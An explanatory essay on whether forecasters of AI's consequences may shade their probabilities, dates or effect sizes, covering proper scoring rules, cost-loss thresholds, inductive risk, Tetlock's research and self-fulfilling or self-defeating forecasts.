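# Whether Deliberately Biased Forecasts of AI's Consequences Can Be Justified

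## What is a deliberately biased forecast?

A deliberately biased forecast gives a probability, date or size of effect that differs from the one the forecaster believes, in order to influence its audience. Suppose a forecaster believes that a certain catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening within ten years. She tells a minister that the chance is 30%, because she expects him to ignore a 10% risk but act on a 30% one. Changing a forecast in this way is shading.

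People now disagree about whether to shade forecasts about artificial intelligence. Researchers, executives and politicians publish estimates of how many jobs AI will replace, how likely it is to kill large numbers of people, and when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as humans. Governments and investors act on these estimates long before anyone can check them. Some people therefore think forecasts should lean towards alarm, so that companies and governments take care. Others think they should lean towards hope, so that people build and invest. Still others think forecasters should report only what the evidence supports.

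### Calibration and scoring

A forecast is a claim about an outcome that nobody yet knows. "It will rain tomorrow" is a forecast, but "there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow" is easier to grade fairly, because it states how sure the forecaster is. One test of such forecasts is whether the forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. One event is not enough to tell whether she is calibrated.

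Calibration is also not enough on its own. In a town where it rains one day in ten, someone who says "10%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A better forecaster might identify the half of the year when it never rains and say "0%" on those days and "20%" on the rest. She is also calibrated, but her forecasts are more informative. Statisticians call this ability to sort cases refinement. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) explains that the Brier score, the most widely used method for grading forecasts, splits into a calibration part and a refinement part.

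The Brier score is an example of a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule assigns a penalty based on the stated probability and the actual outcome. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, present it as a game between a forecaster and Nature. The rule is proper if the forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by stating the probabilities she believes. It is strictly proper if any other forecast would increase her expected penalty.

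For an event that either happens or does not, the Brier penalty is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) gives it in this form and traces such rules to meteorology. The forecaster who believes in a 10% chance can work out what each possible report would cost her:

| Reported probability | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it does not | Penalty she expects, believing 10% |
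|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last column weights the two outcomes by her belief. For a report of 0.3 it is 0.1 × 0.49 + 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.13, and for an honest report it is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the gap between 0.3 and 0.1. The same holds for any belief p and any report r:

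expected penalty = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

*U-Calibration* (2023) gives p(1 − p) as the expected penalty for an honest report. The remaining term, which *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) calls the divergence, is the extra expected penalty for shading the report. Shifts of the same size add the same penalty in either direction, and small shifts add very little. For example, reporting 12% instead of 10% adds 0.0004.

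Not every plausible rule works this way. If the penalty were the distance between the report and the outcome, the same forecaster's expected penalty would be 0.18 for honestly reporting 10% and only 0.10 for saying that the catastrophe cannot happen. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) warns that a rule that is not proper can give a forecaster a reason to misstate her beliefs.

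A proper scoring rule settles what a forecaster should say only if she cares about nothing but her score. The forecaster in the minister's office may think the minister's action matters far more than the 0.04 of a point she expects to lose by shading. If the catastrophe does happen, shading will have improved her score, because her penalty will be 0.49 instead of 0.81. Only a long run of similar forecasts would expose her, and there is no such run for AGI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that AGI is a one-time event that has not occurred, so nobody can yet test whether forecasts of it are calibrated. They add that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to forecasts of AGI.

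Rewards can also fail to encourage honest forecasts when the predicted event would change what the rewards are worth. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, gives the example of a prize for correctly predicting whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth. A forecaster does best to answer "no", because the prize will hardly matter to her if AI does bring such wealth.

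### Bias without shading

A forecast can be badly biased even if the forecaster reports exactly what she believes, because her beliefs may be wrong. *Hurdles* points out that people who practise on short-term questions learn to expect slow change, which works well over months but may mislead them over decades. Their past scores may not reveal the problem. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, it will take fifty years on average to happen, and until then a forecaster who always says "about zero" will score better than one who says 2%.

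Wishful thinking acts earlier than shading, because it changes the belief itself. A 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, which Sarma and colleagues describe, shows how wrong sincere beliefs can be, whatever the cause. Experienced software developers worked 19% more slowly with the AI tools of that time than without them, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

Money and social ties can bias a forecast even when the forecaster doesn't intend to mislead. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023. He said in One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025) that Google had been willing to let him stay and speak freely about AI's risks, but he left partly because he thought nobody can take a company's money without being influenced somewhat by its interests: "Inevitably, you'll do self censorship." Sarma and colleagues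 similarly say that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they may all err in the same direction.

A practical test for deliberate bias is whether the forecaster would give a different number if nobody were going to act on it. Someone who is mistaken or wishful would give the same number. The test is hard to apply to self-censorship, because a person who has learned to avoid a subject may never have worked out a number.

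### Forms of shading

Changing the number, as in the minister's office, is the crudest way to shade a forecast and the easiest to recognise once someone finds the original number. A forecaster can get a similar result without stating anything false.

A forecaster can also shade her forecast by choosing which date to headline. A forecast of when AGI will arrive spreads probability over many years, and she can reduce it to one date in at least two ordinary ways. The median is the date with half the probability on each side, and the mode is the single most likely date. She might think 2029 likelier than any other year and still put half her probability after 2035, because the later years are individually unlikely but numerous. Either date is honest if she says which it is. She is shading if she announces 2029 as "when AGI arrives" because it will frighten people, or 2035 because it will calm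 them.

The choice of definition can move the date much further. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two questions sound alike to most people, and a writer can pick whichever date better conveys urgency or calm.

A speaker can also bias a forecast by selectively emphasising evidence. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, while research on the Danish labour market found minimal effects through early 2024. A speaker who gives only the user figure, knowing that the employment data suggest slower change, leads her audience to expect a faster upheaval than she does. Giving only the Danish result has the opposite effect.

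Forecasters can also bias a forecast by presenting the worst case as the expected one. Suppose an economist thinks AI will most likely raise unemployment by one percentage point, but has a 5% chance of raising it by ten. If she says "AI could raise unemployment by ten points", her statement is true, but listeners will probably take it as her forecast. If she chose the wording for that reason, she has misreported the size of the effect she expects.

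Silence is the hardest form to judge. In October 2026 staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath before the New York City Council. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026) quotes the council's Speaker, Julie Menin, concluding that none of the companies "can quantify the risk of something cataclysmic happening". A witness is shading if they have an estimate and withhold it to keep the council calm, but not if they have no estimate or no authority to give a private guess as the company's view. We can't tell from the exchange alone which was the case.

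### Scenarios, conditional forecasts and advocacy

Some statements look like shaded forecasts but aren't, provided that the speaker labels them. A scenario, such as *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a detailed story of one possible future, not necessarily the most likely one. Military planners prepare for contingencies they think improbable, and Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts similarly, to decide what to prepare for. A scenario becomes a shaded forecast when its writer lets people mistake an unlikely story for what is expected to happen.

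A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if someone does or does not take a stated action. The forecaster in the minister's office might believe that the catastrophe has a 30% chance if the government does nothing, and a 10% chance overall because she expects the government to act. She can then honestly tell him "30% if you do nothing". If she leaves out "if you do nothing", she is shading again. *Hurdles* notes as a weakness of such forecasts that once the government acts, nobody can find out whether the 30% was right.

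In open advocacy, a forecaster reports their actual estimate and argues about what to do in response. Someone who says "I put the risk at 10%, and I think that is far too high" is calling for action while accurately reporting their estimate. The minister can accept the estimate without accepting the advice.

### Accusations in the AI debate

People in the AI debate accuse one another of bias in three directions: overstating danger, overstating promise and understating danger.

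Accusations of overstating AI's dangers intensified in the autumn of 2026. *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports a letter in which Moreno, a Republican senator, accused Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of an "alarmist approach" and cited his estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and called the worries "made up", according to *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026).

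Hinton made the opposite charge in his 2025 interview. He said that many people in big companies understand the risks and that many are "downplaying the risks publicly".

Amodei too was accused of overstating AI's promise, over a forecast that sounds like a warning. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He accused companies and governments of understating the danger and told them to stop "sugar-coating" what was coming. CNN (2025) replied that Amodei "is a salesman", with an interest in making his product look inevitable and frighteningly powerful.

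None of this establishes intent. A motive is weak evidence because one can be found for almost any forecast. Analysts in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) suggest that calls for caution may make the companies more attractive to investors before they list their shares. Moreno, considering the same planned listing, could not understand how Anthropic could ask Americans to invest in a product that it says might kill them. Disagreement inside a company is also weak evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, had found no material rise in US unemployment from AI, which seems to conflict with Amodei's forecast. But McCrory was describing the effect so far, while Amodei's forecast runs to 2030. Two colleagues can also sincerely disagree.

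Better evidence would come from comparing what a person says in public with what they believe. A private message giving a different probability would be strong evidence, as would a draft in which someone raised a figure "to get their attention". It would also be suspicious if someone gave investors and legislators different numbers in the same week, with no new evidence in between, or made a large personal bet against their own forecast.

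When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", one employee wrote in a private group chat, "It’s what we’ve all been saying." The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes the message and a follow-up, "It’s just public-facing now." These messages are evidence against the idea that Coxon invented his alarm for the public. They also weakly suggest that some of his colleagues had been more worried than they said publicly. However, the messages contain no probabilities, and a few employees' views do not represent the whole company's.

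In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026), a blogger and one of the writers of *AI 2027*, points out that Amodei was already discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Researchers with no stake in the companies share the worry. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Coxon and Kokotajlo put large sums in company shares at risk by leaving. Alexander concludes that the stories of a corporate plot are "clearly false". His evidence is strong against the claim that the fear is invented, but weaker against the claim that people shade their forecasts, because someone who has been sincerely worried since 2013 can still say 25% when he believes 15%. To show that Amodei did so, Moreno would need a lower figure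 that Amodei gave in private, and Hinton would likewise need higher private figures from the people he accuses.

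## Should a forecast lean towards the costlier error?

A common argument for overstating risk in AI forecasts is that missing a catastrophe is much worse than raising a false alarm. If a forecaster warns of a catastrophe that never comes, companies and governments waste some money and delay some useful products. If she plays down a catastrophe that does come, many people may die. On this argument, a forecaster who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% should report 30%.

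The standard reply is that one error is indeed worse than the other, but that this should affect the decision rather than the forecast. A good decision requires separate estimates of how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. An engineer who expects a bridge to carry 40 tonnes may build it to hold 120, because a collapse would be far worse than spending more on steel. She can still report that she expects a load of 40 tonnes.

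The word "conservative" causes confusion because people apply it to both forecasts and decisions. A conservative forecast is usually a modest one, while a conservative decision guards against bad outcomes. A company that skips its safety tests because it assumes AI will change very little is making a reckless decision based on a conservative forecast.

The cautious direction also depends on who is using the forecast. A water company that fears a drought plans for less rain than it expects, while a dam engineer who fears a flood plans for more, so a single biased rainfall forecast can't be cautious for both. An early date for AGI looks cautious to a regulator worried about missing safeguards, but a late date looks cautious to a pension fund deciding how much to invest in AI companies.

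*Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) recommends the same separation for American intelligence. Analysts should estimate probabilities, and elected officials should decide how much each kind of error matters. An official might think even a 1% chance of missing a hostile weapons programme is intolerable, a view the journalist Ron Suskind ascribed to Vice President Dick Cheney. The official can argue for that view in public but shouldn't press the analysts to raise their estimate.

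Tetlock and Mellers admit that officials may not want to make this trade-off. Few politicians would say publicly how many false alarms they would accept to catch one radiological bomb. An analyst who deliberately biases her estimate makes that choice for them, without voters seeing it.

### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists use a simple model to work out who should act on a forecast. Suppose a precaution costs C and would completely prevent a loss of L. Without the precaution, someone who gives the disaster a probability p expects to lose p × L. The precaution is worth its cost if

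p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L.

The ratio C / L is the cost-loss threshold. If the loss is twenty times the cost, the threshold is 0.05, so an honest forecast of 10% is enough to justify acting. The threshold is low because the loss from a miss is so large, so raising the forecast as well would count that loss twice.

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 0.1 chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will hit a city this year but reports 0.3. A hospital, a university and a museum would each lose $1 million in the attack. Protection costs them different amounts because their computer systems differ.

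| | Cost of protection | Threshold | If told 0.1 | If told 0.3 | Expected effect of the shading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | $50,000 | 0.05 | Buys it | Buys it | None |
| University | $200,000 | 0.2 | Does not | Buys it | $100,000 worse off |
| Museum | $500,000 | 0.5 | Does not | Does not | None |

Only the university acts differently. It spends $200,000 to avoid an expected loss of $100,000 (0.1 × $1 million). By the forecaster's own belief, she has given the university bad advice, even though it will be glad of the protection if the attack comes.

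The same thing happens with any numbers. Raising a forecast from 0.1 to 0.3 only changes the decisions of people whose thresholds lie between the two, all of whom were right not to act. Understating the danger does the same kind of harm. If she reported 0.03, the hospital would save $50,000 but expose itself to an expected loss of $100,000.

Under this model, forecasts of the worst disasters also seem to need the least exaggeration. When a precaution costs a hundredth of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking at any probability above 1%, so a listener who weighs the costs correctly will take it whether the forecast is 10% or 30%.

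Not every listener weighs the costs of error correctly. The minister who ignores a 10% risk may be applying a rule of thumb, such as "worry about things that are more likely than not", without asking what the precaution costs. Shading the forecast might then offset his mistake with a second one. The forecaster could instead tell him that his threshold should be 5%, which would also help him with the next risk.

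### Stacking

A forecast often passes through several people before it reaches the person who decides, and each of them may raise it to be safe. Suppose an analyst believes that a disaster has a 10% chance of happening. She doubles the figure and tells an adviser 20%. The adviser takes this as her honest estimate, doubles it for the same reason, and tells the minister 40%.

A minister with a threshold of 0.25 will now pay for a precaution that costs two and a half times the loss he should expect it to prevent. The analyst and the adviser each added a margin that seemed reasonable, but together they quadrupled the estimate of the risk. The minister can't undo this unless he knows how many people adjusted the figure and by how much. If the analyst later hears that the minister's office puts the risk at 40%, she may take this as independent evidence that her own estimate was too low.

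Stacking is harder to notice when people give forecasts in words instead of numbers. Tetlock and Mellers point out that a reader of an intelligence report can't tell whether "quite possible" means one chance in ten or seven in ten. An analyst can therefore turn "possible" into "quite possible", and an adviser can turn that into "likely", without anyone obviously changing the estimate. Vague wording also leaves analysts open to suspicion from both sides. Liberals often suspect conservative analysts of inflating the chance that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, while conservatives suspect liberal analysts of playing down the North Korean and Iranian nuclear programmes.

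### Inductive risk

People who reply that values belong in the decision assume that a scientist can estimate a probability without making value judgements. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1950s. They call the problem inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgements as part of their work. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist must decide when she has enough, and how much is enough depends on how serious a mistake would be. She should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

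Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. He added that a scientist couldn't choose one standard of evidence to suit everyone, because a batch of vaccine might be intended for children or for animals. Likewise, no single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" is right for both the hospital and the university.

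Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said a scientist who reports a probability of 10% must first accept the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, and she has to decide when she has enough evidence for that too.

In 2000, Heather Douglas applied the argument to studies of whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer. Pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Someone had to classify the doubtful slides before anyone could calculate a risk. Counting them as tumours makes a false alarm more likely and a missed danger less likely. Douglas argued that scientists should consider the consequences of both errors when they make such choices.

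Gregor Betz answered in 2013 that scientists can avoid many of these choices by hedging. A pathologist can report twelve clear tumours and five doubtful ones. A climate scientist can give a range, or state which assumptions a result depends on. Once a claim is cautious enough that nobody could reasonably doubt it, the scientist no longer has to weigh the consequences of being wrong. The drawback is that a minister may not learn much from a heavily hedged claim.

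Betz's answer seems right for most AI forecasts, although hedging can't remove every judgement. Suppose a forecaster finds two models of AI risk equally credible, one giving 5% and the other 15%. She can report both figures and say that her own estimate is 10%. If she reports only the 15% because underestimating the risk would be worse than overestimating it, she is shading her forecast. In either case, she had to decide that those two models were worth considering, and her values may have influenced that decision.

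But even if Rudner and Douglas are right, their argument doesn't justify shading a forecast. It concerns choices that the evidence leaves open. Once the forecaster has made those choices and believes the probability is 10%, the argument gives her no reason to write 30%. Douglas argued in later work that values may help a scientist decide how much evidence is enough, but may not serve as evidence.

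Rudner's argument is much stronger for warnings, because a forecaster must either give a warning or not. Tetlock and Mellers imagine two forecasters who are equally good at telling unstable governments from stable ones. One warns at slight signs of trouble, and so misses few revolutions but raises many false alarms. The other waits for stronger signs, which means fewer false alarms but more missed revolutions. Both can be honest, provided that people know what their warnings mean. A forecaster can decide to warn when the risk is 10% without claiming that it is 30%.

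Changing how readily forecasters warn doesn't make them any better at spotting danger. Critics blamed American intelligence agencies for missing the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then for seeing weapons in Iraq that weren't there. Tetlock and Mellers describe how this kind of blame can lead an agency to warn more readily after a miss, until people accuse it of raising false alarms, and then less readily until the next miss.

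### "I made the right mistake"

Forecasters sometimes say after a failure that they leaned towards caution on purpose. Tetlock examined this defence in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, describe the study behind it. Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and had collected 82,361 of their forecasts by 2003. He called some of them hedgehogs, because they interpreted everything through one favourite theory, and others foxes, because they drew on many ideas. The foxes were usually more accurate. The Long Now Foundation (2007), summarising a talk by Tetlock, adds that the hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term forecasts, though they occasionally got the most distant ones right.

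*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the book, reports that hedgehogs tended to defend their errors by saying "I made the right mistake", since it was better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock tried adjusting the scores to allow for this. If the hedgehogs had leaned towards the less serious error, a score that penalises that error lightly should have helped them catch up, but none of his adjustments closed the gap. Caution therefore doesn't explain why the hedgehogs did worse. Some of them may still have leaned on purpose, since someone can exaggerate dangers deliberately and also be bad at telling which dangers are real.

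Another reason to doubt the defence is that people offered it after they had been wrong. Collins reports that experts also excused their own failures as near misses, but almost never extended the same excuse to rivals whose predictions had nearly come true.

Adjusted scores are safer for judging old forecasts than for rewarding new ones. Suppose a grader uses the Brier score but multiplies the penalty by four whenever the event happens, because misses are worse. A forecaster who believes 10% and reports r then expects a penalty of

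0.1 × 4 × (1 − r)² + 0.9 × r².

This comes to about 0.33 if she reports 10% and 0.28 if she reports 30%. Her best report is about 31%, so the rule is no longer proper and rewards her for shading. Tetlock and Mellers suggest that intelligence agencies could offer their overseers a choice of scores weighted this way. The agencies would have to avoid basing analysts' pay and promotion on such scores, or the analysts would learn to shade their forecasts.

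Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, used proper scoring rules partly to discourage "shading one's forecasts to avoid the more distasteful mistake". In 1988 and 1997 they asked people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. They suspected that specialists would exaggerate the danger because making their subject look urgent can help their careers. Forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but specialists did so less than the others. Forecasts of changes to national borders, which can also mean war, were too low on average.

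This is weak evidence against the idea that experts on grave dangers always lean towards alarm. Only four specialists in nuclear weapons took part in 1988 and eleven in 1997. They could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, so someone who believed 4% had to choose between zero and 10%. The researchers also promised the forecasters anonymity, and nobody was going to act on the answers, so the forecasters had little reason to bias them.

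Extreme forecasts can still be useful to someone who collects several. Tschoegl, who used to forecast the Japanese economy for a bank, found that fund managers consulted optimists and pessimists to learn the range of possible outcomes. Tschoegl and Armstrong note that the hedgehogs' average forecast was close to the foxes' because the hedgehogs' errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Errors from deliberate shading would cancel only if both sides shaded by similar amounts and listeners heard both. Tschoegl and Armstrong also cite experiments in which people who argued for what they believed prompted more rethinking than people who played devil's advocate. This is a reason to seek out sincere optimists and pessimists, but not to have forecasters pretend to be either.

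### Planning for AGI

In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues discuss whether governments should plan for AGI to arrive soon because preparing too little would be worse than preparing too much. Three language models, GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, drafted most of the text, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it. Companies with a stake in AI policy built all three models, so readers have reason to look for slant, but they can still judge the argument on its merits.

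If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and regulators may improvise badly. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, governments that started early will have spent money on technical staff and ways to test and monitor AI systems, which they would probably want anyway.

However, money governments spend on speculative dangers can't go to present ones. Hasty regulation may favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back open-source developers, and obstruct defensive uses of AI. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. Sarma and colleagues warn that the appeal to asymmetric costs "can justify almost any level of precautionary spending" if taken far enough.

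They recommend starting with measures that are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as government expertise in testing AI systems. Measures that make sense only if AGI is close, such as aggressive safety requirements in the near term, should depend on explicit assumptions about timing. Governments should revisit those assumptions when, for example, AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or when AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

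This advice is about what to do, and it does not require anyone to publish an earlier date than she believes. In the cost-loss model, a cheap testing programme has such a low threshold that it is worth having whether the chance of AGI by 2030 is 5% or 30%. The choice between those figures matters for expensive measures with high thresholds, which a shaded forecast could lead a government to adopt wrongly.

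### When the listener bears only part of the loss

The best case for shading concerns a listener who weighs his own costs correctly but has no reason to care about everyone else's. Suppose an AI company can take a precaution that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20, of which the company would bear 4 and the public 16. The company expects to gain from the precaution only if the probability of the loss exceeds 1/4, but society as a whole expects to gain if it exceeds 1/20.

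If the true probability is 0.1, taking the precaution has these expected effects:

| | Company | Public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the precaution | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Expected loss prevented | +0.4 | +1.6 | +2 |
| Net effect | −0.6 | +1.6 | +1 |

If a forecaster honestly tells the company that the probability is 0.1, the company does nothing, because it would spend 1 to save an expected 0.4. If she says 0.3, the company expects to save 1.2 and takes the precaution. This leaves it 0.6 worse off than if she had been honest, but the public gains 1.6. The standard reply doesn't resolve this case, because the company has already counted its own costs in its decision but not the public's losses.

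The same arithmetic can justify overstating AI's benefits. If an investment of 1 has a 10% chance of producing benefits worth 20, and the investor would keep only 4 of them, he would expect to lose money. Telling him that the chance is 30% would make the investment look profitable to him, and society would have an expected gain if he made it. Anyone who accepts this argument for overstating AI's dangers should therefore also accept it for overstating the benefits.

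Even if we set aside the objection that she has deceived the company, the forecaster's exaggeration works only under three conditions. She must make only one such forecast, because over many the company would notice that her "30%" events happen about 10% of the time and would adjust for it. The company must also believe her now, since if it suspects exaggeration it may cut the figure back to 10% and do nothing. And other people mustn't rely on the same figure, or some of them will, like the university, pay for protection that isn't worth its cost.

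She must also be right about the loss to society, which may be harder to estimate than the probability. With a true probability of 0.1, the precaution is worth its cost of 1 only if the total loss would be more than 10. Suppose she believes the loss would be 20, but it would really be 8, of which the company still bears 4. The company will act on her 30% as before, and society will spend 1 to prevent an expected loss of 0.8. She is unlikely to discover her error, because the precaution will prevent the disaster that could have shown her the size of the loss.

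## What is an accurate forecast when publishing it changes the outcome?

A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, and the cost-loss model likewise assumes that a forecast has no effect on whether the disaster comes. But forecasts about AI can be reflexive, meaning that publishing them changes the chance of what they predict. Suppose a forecaster says that an AI catastrophe is likely. If governments believe her and respond with safety rules that make it unlikely, her forecast is no longer accurate.

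The advice that forecasters should report what they believe is harder to apply when their beliefs about the future depend on what they are about to publish. If every figure they could publish would turn out to be wrong, they might as well publish the most useful one.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in a 1948 essay. One of his examples was a run on a bank. A sound bank has enough cash for ordinary business but not enough to repay all its depositors at once. If a false rumour spreads that the bank is about to fail, depositors who believe it rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails, making the rumour true.

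Publishing a self-defeating forecast makes it false. If a radio station warns of a long traffic jam on a bridge, so many drivers may take another route that the bridge stays clear.

Publishing a forecast of AGI could speed up or delay its arrival. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, much as chipmakers helped Moore's law come true by planning around it. The same forecasts may prompt governments to regulate, which could slow development. It is hard to tell in advance which effect will be larger.

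### The fixed-point result

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people's reactions to a public forecast can make it wrong. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) describes how later economists answered him. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that under two conditions at least one published forecast, called a fixed point, will still be accurate after people react to it. The outcome must stay within fixed limits, as a probability does, and the public's reaction must be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome.

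A graph shows why. Its horizontal axis is the published probability, from 0 to 1, and its vertical axis is the true probability that results from publishing it, on the same scale. A diagonal line from the bottom left corner to the top right marks every point where the two are equal, and a curve shows how the true probability responds to each published figure. If the forecaster publishes 0, the true probability can't be lower, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. If she publishes 1, the true probability can't be higher, so the curve ends on or below the diagonal. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the published probability at that point is an accurate forecast.

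The proof doesn't work if the reaction jumps. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70%. For one type of patient, the chance of dying is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Any prediction over 70% therefore lowers the chance to 20%, while any other prediction leaves it at 90%. No prediction is accurate, because the curve jumps over the diagonal at 70%.

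Perdomo shows that a forecaster can still be accurate on average in such cases by choosing between figures at random. The model could predict 70% for five out of every seven of these patients and just over 70% for the other two. Only those two would get extra care, so the average chance of dying would be (5 × 90% + 2 × 20%) / 7 = 70%, as predicted. But the hospital would have denied five patients care they needed. Perdomo also warns that forecasts can pass demanding tests of calibration while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. Being right on average is also little use for forecasting AGI, because it will arrive only once.

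### A self-defeating warning

Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 0.4 chance of happening if nobody publishes a forecast. If a famous forecaster publishes a probability q, governments take precautions in proportion to it, and the true chance falls to

0.4 − q/2,

or to zero if that would be negative. Her forecast is accurate if q = 0.4 − q/2, which gives q ≈ 0.27.

Before anyone reacted, the forecaster believed the chance of the outcome was 0.4, but she knows that publishing that number will reduce the true chance to 0.2. She could honestly publish 0.4 only as a conditional forecast, "0.4 if nobody acts".

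Shading is therefore harder to recognise in a reflexive forecast. The usual test is whether a forecaster would give a different number if nobody were going to act on it. But this forecaster would honestly say 0.4 to people who ignored her and 0.27 to people who listened. A better test here is whether she expects the published figure to be accurate after people have reacted to it.

By that test, publishing 0.8 is shading. But it would also reduce the true chance of catastrophe to zero, while publishing the accurate forecast would leave it at 0.27. The fixed-point result shows that she can publish an accurate forecast, but doing so may not do the most good.

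Whether 0.8 is the most useful figure depends on what the precautions cost. The table shows the expected damage plus the cost of precautions, assuming the catastrophe would cause $100 billion of damage. Cheap precautions cost $2 billion for every 0.1 in the published figure, and expensive ones cost $6 billion.

| Published figure | True chance afterwards | Total with cheap precautions | Total with expensive precautions |
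|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| 0.27 | 0.27 | $32 billion | $43 billion |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | $28 billion | $44 billion |
| 0.80 | 0 | $16 billion | $48 billion |

If precautions are cheap, the forecaster does the most good by publishing 0.8. If they are expensive enough to cost governments more than they save, she does the most good by publishing zero, even though the chance of catastrophe would then be 40%. The accurate figure is 0.27 in both cases, because it depends on how governments react and not on whether their reaction is worth the money. Anyone willing to overstate the risk in the first case to improve the outcome should also be willing to understate it in the second.

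### A choice between accurate forecasts

A forecaster can sometimes do good without being inaccurate. Suppose two countries are deciding whether to start an arms race. If a forecaster they both trust puts the chance of a race below 0.5, each expects the other to hold back, and the true chance is 0.1. If she puts it at 0.5 or higher, each starts building weapons for fear of falling behind, and the true chance is 0.9.

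Either 0.1 or 0.9 would be accurate once published. If she publishes 0.1 because she wants peace, she isn't shading, because she believes 0.1 will be the true chance of a race once the countries have read her forecast. Someone who publishes 0.9 to sound realistic is no more honest, and makes a race much more likely. Publishing 0.3 would be shading, even though it also keeps the peace, because she would know the true chance was 0.1.

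*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) describes a similar case in which a newspaper's AI system predicts the chance of a bank run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. In this example, predictions of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate.

The newspaper's first prediction can determine which accurate forecast it ends up with. Under the formula, publishing 55% leads to a true chance of about 54%. If the newspaper then publishes 54%, the chance falls a little further, and repeated corrections bring it down towards 10%. If it starts at 65%, the true chance is about 66%, and repeated corrections raise it towards 90%. An editor who sincerely expected 65% but wanted the chance to fall could publish 10% immediately and be accurate, so he wouldn't need to start the fall by publishing 55%.

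### What the forecaster has to know

To find an accurate forecast, the forecaster has to know how people will react to it. If governments took only a fifth as many precautions as she expected, the true chance of catastrophe would be 0.4 − q/10, where q is the chance she publishes. Publishing 0.27 would then leave the true chance at about 0.37, so she would have understated the danger while trying to be accurate.

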